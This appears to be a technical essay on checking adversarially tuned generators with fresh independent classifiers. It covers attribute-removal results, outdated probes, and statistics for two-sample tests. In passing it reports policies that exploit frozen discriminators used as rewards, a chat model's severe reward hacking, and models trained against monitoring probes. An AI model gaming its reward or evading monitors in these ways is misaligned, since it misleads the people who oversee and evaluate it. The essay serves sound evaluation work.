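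It is unclear why Danihelka and colleagues found memorised training images and Adlam and colleagues did not. The amount of data is an unlikely reason, since Adlam and colleagues trained each face generator on 45,000 images from a collection of more than 200,000 that Danihelka and colleagues also used. The generator designs and the constraints on the critics were quite different. Danihelka and colleagues also usually updated the critic five times for each generator update, while Adlam and colleagues updated it once. Whatever the reason, a generator can pass the memorisation test even when its in-loop score is worthless.

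### Hiding an attribute from a text classifier

The best-known version of this result for text comes from work on fairness. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg wanted a tweet classifier whose decisions could not depend on the writer's race, gender or age. An *encoder*, a small recurrent network, turned each tweet into a vector. One classifier used the vector for the main task, such as predicting whether the tweet was positive or negative. A second classifier, the adversary, was trained to predict one of the writer's demographic attributes from the same vector.

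The two parts trained together. The adversary learned to predict the attribute, and the encoder learned to help the main task while making the adversary fail. In symbols, the encoder minimised

L(main task) − λ L(adversary),

where each L is a prediction loss and λ sets the weight given to hiding the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data so that guessing the attribute would give 50% accuracy. For race, they used labels based on dialect, which makes the attribute unusually easy to recognise from the words.

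On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there. It was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, so judging by the training log, the encoder seemed to have removed the attribute. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they call the attacker, on its vectors. It had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and development sets, but its accuracy reached 56.0%.

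With 10,000 development tweets, the sampling error on such a figure is about half a percentage point, so the gap is too large to be noise. A two-way classifier that is right 49% of the time is as informative as one that is right 51% of the time, because its answers can be reversed. Measured that way, the gap is slightly smaller, at 5 points, which is the figure Elazar and Goldberg report.

The adversary was near chance for every pairing of task and attribute. How much information the encoder had really removed varied a great deal. The last column gives the fall in the attacker's above-chance accuracy, calculated from the other two:

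| Main task | Hidden attribute | Attacker, encoder trained without an adversary | Attacker, encoder trained with one | Above-chance accuracy removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% |

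Adversarial training achieved very little for gender, but a developer who looked only at the adversary would have judged all four encoders about equally successful.

The evidence suggests that memorisation doesn't explain why attackers could still recover the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%, where accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%. Accuracy would have been close to 50% if the encoder and adversary had learned to hide the attribute only in the tweets they trained on. On 166,000 new tweets, the attacker for sentiment and race reached 59.7%.

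Using a larger adversary, weighting its loss more heavily, or training against several adversaries at once did not reliably help either. With five adversaries, the attacker's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task fell from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with two it rose to 57.4%, and with ten the encoder could not learn the main task. Periodically resetting the adversary to new random weights brought no improvement over these methods.

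One of the larger adversaries gave an especially misleading result. With 5,000 hidden units and age as the attribute, the adversary scored within a point of chance, yet the attacker reached 60.2%, slightly more than the 59.4% it reached when training used no adversary. The adversary had become useless for detecting age, but training against it had not reduced the attacker's ability to do so.

To see which tweets revealed the attribute, Elazar and Goldberg also trained ten encoders and ten attackers from different random starts and picked out the tweets that at least nine attackers classified correctly. Words found only in those tweets were rarer, on average, than words found only in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Rare words appear in few training batches, so the encoder has few chances to learn to hide them. This explains only part of the leak. When the researchers combined parts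 of an encoder that leaked heavily with parts of one that leaked little, the recurrent network, which reads the words in sequence, contributed more to the leak than the word representations did.

In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in data on gene activity in mice. They trained a network to predict a mouse's age from these data. An adversary tried to recover the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the source dataset from the features the network's encoder produced, and the encoder learned to prevent it. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder.

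During training, the adversary's loss rose and levelled off, and its predictions became less correlated with the true attributes. A logistic regression trained afterwards on the same features still recovered considerable information about those attributes. Increasing the weight on the adversary's loss reduced the amount recovered in most cases, though not steadily. This is a loose replication, since the new classifier was much simpler than the adversary and Paul and colleagues measured the two differently. But the new classifier's simplicity makes the result more striking, because a linear classifier could find differences that a multilayer network in the training loop no longer detected.

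Paul and colleagues offer two explanations. The adversary may have too little capacity, or the attribute may be correlated with the quantity the network has to predict, so that removing one damages the other. The second explanation is plausible for their data, in which tissue or dataset may well be correlated with age. It cannot explain the results on tweets, because Elazar and Goldberg balanced the attribute within each main-task label. Capacity alone cannot explain those results either, since the attacker and adversary had the same architecture. That leaves the training process itself, in which the adversary has to keep adjusting to an encoder that is adapting to it.

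### Frozen and refitted probes

A classifier can also lose accuracy when nothing is optimising against it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found evidence of this using *probes*, small classifiers that take a network's internal features as input. They applied the probes to public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on programming tasks with GRPO.

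The probes predicted the answer to a simple memory task. A prompt lists several pairs of items, continues with some distracting text, and then gives one item and asks for its partner. The probe is a logistic regression on the model's internal features at the last token of the question. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted one probe to the original model and applied it unchanged to later checkpoints. They also fitted a new probe at each checkpoint:

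| Probe | Accuracy on the original model | Accuracy on the last checkpoint | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.150 |
| Refitted at each checkpoint | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.072 |

The frozen probe's accuracy fell at every successive checkpoint measured. Refitting the probe avoided about half of the total drop in accuracy, which shows that a classifier fitted to one checkpoint's features becomes less suited to later ones. Ordinary training on another task was enough to make the probe outdated, even though its score was never part of the reward and the model therefore gained no reward by evading it.

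Training may have moved the information to different directions in the feature space, where a refitted probe could detect it but a frozen one would misclassify it. Some of the information may also have disappeared. The refitted probe's loss of 0.072 does not measure how much disappeared, because information can remain in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that their figures do not distinguish between the two possibilities.

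The paper does not reconcile the decline in the table with another test on the same series of checkpoints, in which a refitted probe's accuracy showed no detectable trend while the model's own accuracy on the memory task, with ten pairs, fell from 0.590 to 0.510. All of these measurements come from a single training run, so the frozen probe's decline is the firmer finding, and the size of the gap between the two probes is less certain.

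The frozen probe had become outdated but was still useful, since its accuracy of 0.714 is far above guessing. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, by contrast, the policy learned to exploit the frozen discriminator that served as its reward, and the discriminator ended up usually ranking the policy's responses above the experts'. Training against a probe need not destroy the underlying signal, however. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that after language models were fine-tuned against probes of their internal features, newly trained probes could still detect the targeted property about as well as before.

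### How far this applies to generated text

The most transferable finding is that two sets of examples can still differ when a classifier scores near chance on them during training. Elazar and Goldberg showed this with an attacker that had no advantage in architecture or data, and Adlam and colleagues found much the same in images. Their results depend on one network adapting to another, as a policy does when trained against a discriminator. However, the gap of seven percentage points between two small classifiers of tweet vectors can't be used to predict what a fresh classifier built on a modern language model would find in a policy's stories.

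The gap may be smaller in text. The image generators and tweet encoders received gradients through the discriminator, which specified how to change each output to alter its score. A policy tuned by reinforcement learning receives only the score of each text it writes, which makes it harder to find the discriminator's small, specific errors. Words are also discrete, so a policy cannot make the imperceptible adjustments that an image generator can make to its pixels.

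Other differences point towards a larger gap. The tweet encoder could change the vectors of both groups of writers to make the groups resemble each other, whereas a policy can change only its own text, not the human reference text. Full responses can also differ in many more ways than short vectors can, from word choice to the order of an argument. Limited access to the discriminator has not prevented crude exploitation, since the policies that learned to write far too much against frozen discriminators received only scores.

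The findings about memorisation are harder to transfer to text. Danihelka and colleagues found that a Wasserstein GAN's output was closer to its training images than to test images, even though the generator had no direct access to either. In the reinforcement-learning stage, a policy also usually learns about the reference texts only through the discriminator's scores, so this indirect access may not prevent copying. Many text projects also begin by training the policy to imitate the reference texts directly, which makes memorising them much easier. The comparison of training and test examples would therefore be worth repeating for text, with an independent discriminator trained on a third set of references.

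Their likelihood check transfers more easily to text because a language model assigns an exact probability to any text. Developers can therefore measure whether new human text has become less probable under a tuned policy. This needs no classifier and could reveal that a policy has stopped producing much of what people write. It would not measure the quality of the text the policy still produces. Likelihood and apparent quality can diverge, as in the face experiments, where the generators that gave real photographs higher probability produced less coherent faces.

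The frozen probe is the least direct comparison. It reads the model's own features, which change whenever training changes the model's weights. A frozen discriminator with its own backbone reads only text, so the same text always produces the same features and score. It can become outdated only if the policy starts to write different text. The results on probes therefore apply most directly to evaluators that read the policy's internal features or share a backbone that is still training.

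Recent work on tuned text offers partial substitutes for a fresh classifier. Damani and colleagues used stylistic features, which can reveal only the differences they thought to measure. Ma and colleagues compared two discriminators, but each had trained in its own training loop, so neither was trained fresh on a frozen checkpoint.

Adlam and colleagues' design would provide the missing test. During a run, developers would train an auxiliary discriminator on the same texts as the in-loop one, without using the auxiliary's scores as reward. Afterwards, they would train independent discriminators on saved checkpoints. If the image results hold for text, the auxiliary and independent discriminators should largely agree and detect differences that the in-loop one no longer detects. All three should give similar results if learning from scores alone protects a discriminator from exploitation.

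## How to build a fresh classifier

*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) reports a small version of the missing test. Li, Monroe and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune a dialogue model against a discriminator, then trained a separate evaluator, which shared no parameters with the discriminator, to tell the model's replies from human ones. The evaluator was right 95.1% of the time for a model trained by plain imitation, which always chose the most probable next word. It was right 90.2% of the time for the best adversarially trained model, whose replies were therefore only a little harder to recognise. The results table doesn't give the training discriminator's accuracy on the same dialogues, so it doesn't show how far the two classifiers disagreed.

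*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the general method, called a *classifier two-sample test*. The test starts from the hypothesis that two sets of examples come from the same distribution. A classifier trains on part of each set, and if it does clearly better than chance on the rest, the hypothesis is probably false. With text, most of the work is choosing and cleaning the examples.

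### The procedure

1. Freeze the checkpoint. Generate every policy text from one saved copy of the weights, and choose that copy by a rule fixed in advance, such as the last training step, and not by its held-out score.

2. Sample with the settings used in deployment, on prompts absent from training. These settings control how randomly the model picks each word, and they can matter more than the tuning. When Li and colleagues drew words at random from the imitation-trained model's probabilities, their evaluator's accuracy dropped from 95.1% to 62.8%. If training and deployment use different settings, take a second sample with the training ones, since the in-loop discriminator scored that kind of text.

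3. Take reference text that the in-loop discriminator never saw. Set it aside before training begins, and keep it out of the policy's imitation stage too, because a policy can reproduce text it has memorised. New references must also pass the same filter as the old ones. Damani and colleagues kept only Reddit stories with high comment scores, so a fresh classifier trained on unfiltered stories might learn to recognise the unpopular ones.

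4. Split by prompt and by author or source. Damani and colleagues kept the coding problems in their training and test data separate, and a fresh classifier needs the same precaution. Otherwise, if the policy gives nearly the same answer to a prompt every time, the classifier can succeed by remembering that answer. Everything a person wrote has the label "human", so a classifier that recognises the person also gets the label right. If prolific authors link most of the prompts together, keep one text per author.

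5. Remove artefacts. A token limit cuts some policy texts off in mid-sentence, and text copied from web pages often has stray spaces and line breaks. Run one cleaning script over both sides. Raise the token limit if possible, because deleting the truncated texts would remove the policy's longest answers. Then train a tiny classifier on whitespace, punctuation and the last few characters alone. If it does well, find out why, since some punctuation habits are real. Length can be a real habit too, and matching the lengths changes the question that the accuracy answers.

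6. Train, tune and test on three separate splits. Use the tuning split to choose the learning rate and the stopping point, and the test split once, for the final figure. Suppose the two sources are identical and a developer tries 20 classifiers on a test split of 400 texts. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 55% on average by luck. Each split also needs equal numbers of policy and reference texts. Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Approaches for Auto-Encoding Generative Adversarial Networks*, assume equal class probabilities when they read a density ratio off a classifier's odds.

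7. Repeat over seeds. Change the classifier's starting weights and the assignment of texts to splits, and report the mean and spread of all the runs. This doesn't show how much a second reinforcement-learning run would differ, which takes a second run.

8. Run the same recipe on the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, with the same prompts, references and classifier design.

9. Score the in-loop discriminator, as it stood at the frozen checkpoint, on the identical test split.

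Long, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Tabular Language Models via Iterative Reward-Guided Post-Training*, show why the earlier checkpoint matters. They tuned language models that write rows of synthetic data tables, using a reward that was higher the less certain a classifier was whether a row was real. The AUC of the classifier they used for evaluation, averaged over five datasets, fell from 0.817 before tuning to 0.681 after, so the tuning had clearly made the rows harder to recognise as synthetic. Without the first figure, the second would look like a plain failure, since chance is 0.5. They caution that a classifier is not fully independent evidence when another classifier supplied the reward.

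### Four degrees of independence

A fresh classifier can reuse much of the in-loop discriminator or none of it. Building several versions, from least to most independent, can help locate the failure.

| Fresh classifier | What it shares with the in-loop discriminator | Likely explanation if it is the first to find a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh head on the in-loop backbone | The backbone, as tuned during training | The features contain the difference, but the old head ignored it or was out of date |
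| Fresh head on the original backbone, kept frozen | The backbone's weights from before discriminator training | Discriminator training discarded the difference, or the policy learned to hide it from the tuned features |
| Full retraining of the same pretrained model | The design and the starting point | The text contains the difference, but neither set of ready-made features exposes it to a small head |
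| Full training of a different model family | Possibly some pretraining data | The first family represents the difference poorly |

A fresh head alone can understate the difference between policy and reference texts because it receives only the backbone's features. If both produce the same distribution of features, every possible head scores 50%, however different the texts are. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* that a network that compresses its input can map different distributions to the same one.

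The policy in the earlier example used bulleted lists at the human rate but ended far too many texts with a question. If the backbone's features record lists but not closing questions, a fresh head scores 50%. Retraining the whole network could make the features record closing questions again and raise the accuracy to 75%.

The in-loop backbone is especially likely to have such gaps. Its training favoured whatever separated earlier versions of the policy from the references, and the policy has since been adapting to its scores. *ROAD* (2026) found signs of this adaptation in an image generator trained against a critic that read a backbone's features through one random mixing. The researchers froze several checkpoints and fitted new linear classifiers to the mixed features. From about step 2,500, the classifiers separated real from generated images less well through the mixing used in training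 than through newly drawn ones, particularly with features from shallow layers.

Like those linear classifiers with the training mixing, a fresh head on the in-loop backbone is new but reads features the policy has already adapted to. The effect may be weaker for text, because the policy gets no gradients through the discriminator.

The old head in the same experiment failed in a different way. When *ROAD* swapped in eight new mixings but kept the critic's head and the images fixed, the critic's margin between real and generated images fell to about zero, from between 5.1 and 5.3 for most of the run. An old head is therefore useless on features it didn't train with. Each backbone needs its own head, because moving the in-loop head to the original backbone would not test that backbone fairly.

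Replacing a classifier head has little effect when nothing has adapted to the old one. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) trained an image network without any feedback from the small classifier attached to it. The researchers then discarded that classifier, froze the network and trained a new classifier for 50 passes through the data. The new classifier's accuracy was 79.8% on one image collection and 47.3% on another, compared with 80.1% and 47.6% for the original. Replacement itself therefore does not explain a gap of several points between an in-loop head and a fresh one.

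A fresh classifier head on an untouched backbone can detect ordinary machine text very well. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) reports that simple classifiers fitted to the features of BERT, an older and fairly small language model, reached 90.5% to 98.8% accuracy on text from six generators. But none of those generators, which included GPT-2 and LLaMA, had been tuned to fool a discriminator.

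General-purpose features may be less suited to detecting what remains after such tuning. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) compared a classifier trained directly on images with one trained on the frozen features of DINOv2, a general image network. The frozen features worked well for recognising generated images, including those from other generators, but captured the traces of one particular generator less distinctly. Adversarial training plausibly removes the marks common to most machine text first. If so, the policy's own peculiarities will remain, and a classifier that uses frozen features may be poor at finding them.

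Having the head use features from several layers, rather than only the last, is an easy way to improve either kind of fresh-head test. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports detector scores of 0.896 to 0.978 across four test settings, which fell by 0.036 to 0.077 when the detector used only the last layer's features.

Full retraining can find differences that the ready-made features omit, but it has many more weights to fit, so it may do worse than a fresh head when trained on only a few hundred texts. If a fresh head finds a difference and full retraining does not, the likely reason is too little data or a bad learning rate. The difference is still real if the head found it on unseen texts.

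Even after full retraining, a classifier keeps any errors it inherited from the shared pretrained model. This matters most when the discriminator began as a copy of the model being tuned. Switching to a different model family can also improve detection. In the linear-probing study, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in all four settings, by 0.001 to 0.029. Going from 4 to 32 billion parameters within the Qwen family added 0.005 to 0.019. The researchers suggest that a model's design may matter more than its size.

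A developer who can build only one fresh classifier should fully train a model from a different family, because the developer first needs to know whether the texts differ at all. The other three are mainly useful for finding out why the in-loop discriminator missed the difference.

Sometimes the in-loop discriminator misses a difference because its input leaves it out. For stories, the discriminator of Damani and colleagues reads a short description of the plot, style and tone, written by another language model. When they gave it whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. A fresh classifier that reads whole stories differs from this discriminator in both its input and its weights. Training one fresh classifier on the descriptions and another on the stories separates the effects of these two changes. If only the second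 finds a difference, the descriptions left it out, and a better discriminator network would not have helped.

### Recognising a classifier that is too weak

An accuracy of 50% can mean that the texts match or that the classifier is too weak to tell them apart. Bischoff and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two distributions simple enough to calculate the best possible accuracy, which is 65%. A neural network trained on too few samples scored about 50%, and so did one with too few hidden units. They add that a developer can get a flattering result by putting too little effort into the classifier.

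A learning curve can help show whether a classifier needs more training data. It comes from training the same classifier on, say, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 texts from each side, and testing every version on the same split. If the accuracies are 52%, 55%, 59%, 64% and 68%, the curve is still rising, and the result is "at least 68%". If they level off at 68%, more data will probably not help this classifier, but a larger one might do better. Repeating the curve with two or three model sizes tests whether it does.

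A curve that stays flat at 50% is harder to interpret, because accuracy may rise only with more data than the developer has. In a two-dimensional example, Bischoff and colleagues found that a classifier trained on sets of 50 samples could not distinguish distributions that differed. Its results had stabilized by 1,000 samples. Text varies in far more than two ways, so 1,000 texts may not be enough, particularly for detecting subtle differences.

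Accuracy on the training split helps explain a poor test score. A classifier that is right about nearly all its training texts but only half of the test texts has memorised its examples and needs more data or stronger regularisation. If it is also right about only half of the training texts, it may be too small, or the developer may have stopped training too early. Adlam and colleagues trained their independent discriminators for 100,000 steps to reach convergence, a fifth as many as the generators took.

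They also tried both matching each independent discriminator to the size of the in-loop one and using a single standard size throughout, with broadly similar results. A single size is better for comparing checkpoints, because a change in accuracy then can't come from a change in classifier size.

### Control comparisons

Li and colleagues worried about the same ambiguity. An evaluator that assigns labels at random, or gives every dialogue the same label, is right half the time and makes any model look perfect. They therefore gave their evaluators four tests with known answers:

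| Dialogues labelled "human" | Dialogues labelled "machine" | Correct accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 50% |
| Machine | Machine | 50% |
| Human | Random utterances | 100% |
| Human | Human, with each reply replaced by the utterance that followed it | 100% |

They summarised the results as the *evaluator reliability error* (ERE), the average distance between an evaluator's error rate and the correct one:

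ERE = (|e₁ − 0.5| + |e₂ − 0.5| + e₃ + e₄) / 4,

where e₁ to e₄ are the error rates on the four tests. Lower is better. A classifier that counted single words scored 0.232, a simple neural network 0.209, and a hierarchical network similar in structure to the training discriminator 0.193. The best, at 0.152, combined word counts, neural features and the probabilities that a language model gave to the replies.

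An evaluator that guesses at random has an error rate of 0.5 on every test and therefore an ERE of 0.25, so the word-counting classifier barely beat chance. Li and colleagues used the hierarchical network for their main results because it could be trained end to end. The network's ERE of 0.193 is compatible with an average error rate of up to 39% on the two tests where there was a difference to detect. The fourth test is hard, though, because the next line of a conversation is sometimes a good reply.

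Classifying by coin flip also passes the first two tests perfectly, which is a reason to report the four results separately and not only their average. Each result measures a different aspect of the procedure, and the same comparisons work for a modern fresh classifier.

A classifier trained to separate two sets of human text should be about 50% accurate. One version of this test splits the new references randomly by author. A more useful version compares the new references with the references used to train the in-loop discriminator. If a classifier can separate these two collections 60% of the time, they differ in source, period or filtering, and the same difference may account for part of its success on the policy's text. Accuracy well below 50% is also a warning. *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an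 extreme case in which a generator exactly copies every training image. A classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour would then always be wrong, because the nearest neighbour is the copy, which has the opposite label. Stories reposted in both human collections would similarly lower accuracy.

The known-difference test shows whether the procedure can detect a difference that is known to exist. Text from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning is a convenient example, which a current classifier should usually identify easily. Text that has already fooled an evaluator is a harder example. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports severe reward hacking in a chat model rewarded for sounding human, while the reward kept rising. The paper uses the hacked outputs as difficult held-out examples to test several leading models.

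Xu and colleagues used a graded test, which is more informative than one a classifier can only pass or fail. They compared real images with a mixture of real and generated ones and increased the generated share. A sound measure should rise with that share, but some didn't. For example, one distance calculated from raw pixels hardly changed.

For text, suppose that a classifier is right with probability a when every text labelled "policy" really comes from the policy. If only a share t of them do, and the rest are human, the same classifier's expected accuracy is

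0.5 + t(a − 0.5).

A classifier that scores 80% on pure policy text should score 65% when half of that text is replaced with human text, and 53% when nine-tenths is replaced. Retraining at each share and noting where accuracy becomes indistinguishable from 50% gives a rough limit on what the recipe can detect. If the classifier for the tuned policy then scores 50%, any remaining difference is probably below that limit, at least if it is of a similar kind.

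The shuffled-label control is a rerun of the whole recipe, including the choice of settings, with the labels "human" and "policy" assigned at random. The accuracy should be about 50%. A higher figure suggests that some labelled texts are in both the training and test splits, or that somebody picked the best of many runs by its test accuracy. If all of an author's texts are given the same random label, the control can also detect when one author's texts are in both splits.

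Long and colleagues deliberately created a leak of this kind by letting their reward classifier score the same synthetic rows it had trained on. On one dataset, this appeared to improve the synthetic table, reducing a standard measure of its distance from the real table from 0.42 to 0.02. Tuning with properly separated rows left the distance at 0.42. But the leak also made it easier to guess which real records the model had trained on, raising the AUC of an attack that does this from 0.51 to 0.81.

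Li and colleagues added a check for text that is hard to classify because it is bad. They had an evaluator distinguish the model's replies from human replies taken at random from other conversations. It was right 95.2% of the time for their best adversarially trained model but only 67.9% of the time for replies generated by random sampling, which had looked very human in the main test. Those replies were sometimes incoherent or irrelevant, and the evaluator had trouble telling them from both real answers and random lines. For a policy that answers prompts, the equivalent check is to pair human texts with the wrong prompts and see whether the classifier can tell the policy's answers from those.

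### Scoring the in-loop discriminator on the same texts

The accuracy in the training log comes from training prompts and an earlier version of the policy, so it can't replace a new measurement. Both classifiers should score the same test texts, each in the input format it trained on. The story discriminator of Damani and colleagues should therefore receive descriptions of the test stories. They note that their discriminator needs training only on answers that pass the checker, since the others get no reward. If a developer trains it that way, the comparison should also use only passing answers.

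The two classifiers must also do the same task. Many in-loop discriminators compare two answers to a prompt, while a fresh classifier usually labels one text at a time, which is harder. Suppose the scores of human and policy texts follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means one standard deviation apart. The best cut-off then labels 69% of single texts correctly, but the human text outscores the policy text in 76% of random pairs. A developer who compared those figures would find a seven-point gap between two equally good classifiers.

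The simplest measure to use for every classifier is how often it scores the human text above the policy's for the same prompt. This needs no cut-off, so it isn't affected if one classifier scores everything too high. Like GRPO, it compares answers within a prompt. If the in-loop discriminator gets fewer than half of the pairs right, the report should give that figure unchanged. Reversing the discriminator's answers would make it look more accurate but would hide that the reward now favours the policy's text over the human text.

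In *SAGA* (2026), researchers tune small language models for Nordic languages, using a reward based on whether a parser, a program that analyses grammar, accepts the models' sentences. They check the result with Stanza, a parser trained on other data, on the same held-out prompts. They flag a model if the share of sentences accepted by the reward parser exceeds Stanza's average quality score by more than 0.20. But these are different quantities, so some gap could appear even without reward hacking.

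For Icelandic, every gap was large because the texts were so unlike the parsers' training data. In that language, the researchers flag a model if the reward parser's success rate rises while Stanza's falls below its rate for the untuned model. This rule is better because it compares each parser only with its own earlier result. However, they also used Stanza's success rate to choose the number of training rounds for Icelandic, so Stanza was not fully held out in that language.

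The same rule applies to discriminators once both have scored the policy before and after reinforcement learning. Suppose the in-loop discriminator's accuracy on pairs falls from 90% to 55%, while the fresh classifier's falls from 93% to 91%. The policy has learned to evade the in-loop discriminator, but its text is barely harder to recognise. If the fresh classifier's accuracy instead falls from 93% to 70%, the improvement is real but smaller than the reward indicated.

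## Reading a fresh classifier's accuracy

Suppose a test split holds 500 human texts and 500 policy texts, and a fresh classifier labels 560 of the 1,000 correctly. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* works out how far luck could move this result if the two sources were identical. With n independent test texts, accuracy is roughly normal around 0.5, with variance 1/(4n). For 1,000 texts the standard deviation is 0.0158, so

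z = (0.56 − 0.50) / 0.0158 ≈ 3.8.

Luck alone would produce a result this high less than once in 10,000 tests, so the texts almost certainly differ. But z depends heavily on the number of texts. With a million of them, an accuracy of 50.2% gives a z of 4. Michel and Näf (2020) point out in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* that two distributions are seldom exactly the same, so finding that they differ is not always informative. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), writing about generative models in physics in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, likewise warn that any test will find some difference given enough samples. They recommend measuring how large the difference is and where it lies.

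### How large the difference is

Accuracy converts directly into a statement about total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two sources give to any one event. Let A be the set of texts that the classifier labels "human", P(A) the share of human texts in that set, and Q(A) the share of policy texts. With equal numbers from each source, the accuracy is

a = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)),

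which rearranges to 2a − 1 = P(A) − Q(A). Landing in A is one event among many, and the total variation distance is the largest gap over all of them, so it must be at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 0.56 gives 0.12. The classifier might, for instance, accept 62% of the human texts and 50% of the policy's.

That figure ignores sampling error, since a classifier whose true accuracy is 0.54 can easily score 0.56 on one test split. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), which applies the test to self-driving cars, uses the Wilson lower confidence bound:

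a_low = [a + z²/(2n) − z √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

Here z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the classifier gets 560 out of 1,000 correct, a_low is 0.534, so the total variation distance is at least 0.07. This lower bound is the safer figure to report. Michel and Näf construct lower bounds on the distance itself, which they interpret as the smallest fraction of the samples that points to a difference.

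All of these figures are minimums. A better classifier could raise them, and no accuracy, however low, puts a ceiling on the distance.

### A result near chance

Besides a weak classifier, too few test texts can hide a real difference behind an accuracy of 51% or 52%. If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.5 + ε, the chance that a test at significance level α detects it is about

Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

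according to *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the usual level of 0.05, 1,000 test texts detect a true accuracy of 56% about 98% of the time, but a true accuracy of 52% only 35% of the time. Raising the second figure to 80% takes about 3,900 texts.

A classifier that has learned nothing, such as the undertrained network of Bischoff and colleagues, would keep scoring 50% on any number of test texts. A narrow interval around 50% therefore rules out high accuracy only for the classifier tested, and the developer needs the known-difference control to judge how much that classifier can detect.

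The developer also has to split the texts between training and testing. A flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training examples, which leaves fewer for the test. Cross-fitting reduces this problem by using every text once in the test. The developer divides the texts into, say, five parts, trains five classifiers that each leave out a different part, and tests each classifier on the part it left out. In *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, Chen and Lei (2026) prove that a version of this method gives valid results for large samples, provided that changing one training example barely changes the classifier.

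### Texts that share a prompt

The variance of 1/(4n) assumes independent texts, but texts written to the same prompt usually aren't independent. Suppose the 1,000 texts answer only 100 prompts, with five human and five policy texts for each. If the classifier is more accurate on some prompts than on others, its successes are correlated within prompts. With m texts per prompt and a correlation of r between successes on the same prompt, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. For ten texts per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, which reduces z from 3.8 to 2.3.

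Evaluations of language models often neglect this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the correction for clustered questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements it, notes that the corrected standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. Tripling the standard error here would reduce the z of 3.8 to 1.3, which is unremarkable.

A simple remedy is to resample prompts instead of texts. The developer draws 100 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all ten texts for each prompt drawn, and recalculates the accuracy. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is an approximate confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, because it tests several paraphrases of each.

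The usual standard error can also be too large when human and policy answers share a prompt. If a limerick prompt makes every answer look human, the classifier labels the human limerick correctly and the policy's limerick incorrectly, and the two results offset each other. Resampling by prompt works whether the usual standard error is too small or too large.

### AUC and log-odds

The AUC is the chance that a random human text outscores a random policy text, and unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Chen and Lei base their test on the AUC, using a standard error that accounts for the two samples sharing the same inputs, as human and policy answers to one set of prompts do. When each prompt has one answer of each kind, its sum is the share of all policy texts that score below its human text plus the share of all human texts that score above its policy text. The standard error of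 the AUC is the standard deviation of these sums divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

They also test against a tolerance instead of testing for any difference at all. The developer decides beforehand how far above 0.5 the AUC may be, then tests whether the separation (AUC − 0.5) exceeds that limit. Alternatively, the developer can report a lower confidence bound on the separation. If the AUC is 0.62 and its standard error is 0.015, the 95% lower bound is 0.12 − 1.645 × 0.015, or about 0.095. The total variation distance is at least as large as the separation, but accuracy at a well-placed cut-off often gives a stronger bound.

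Accuracy and AUC are both averages, so they can hide a rare but obvious fault. Suppose 5% of the policy's texts contain a phrase that people never write, and the rest match human text perfectly. The best possible accuracy and AUC are then both 52.5%. On 1,000 test texts, half of them from the policy, that accuracy gives a z-score of only 1.6. But about 25 policy texts contain the phrase, and no human text does. If both sources used the phrase equally often, the chance that all 25 texts would come from the policy would be less than 1 in 30 million.

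The log-odds of each text can expose such cases. A classifier's odds that a text is human estimate the density ratio, which Diefenbacher and colleagues call a weight. When the policy matches the reference, nearly all weights are close to 1. Very low weights mark texts that the policy produces too often, and very high weights mark human texts that it hardly ever produces. In the example, most weights would be 1 and a small group would be near 0, which is much more useful to know than the 52.5% accuracy.

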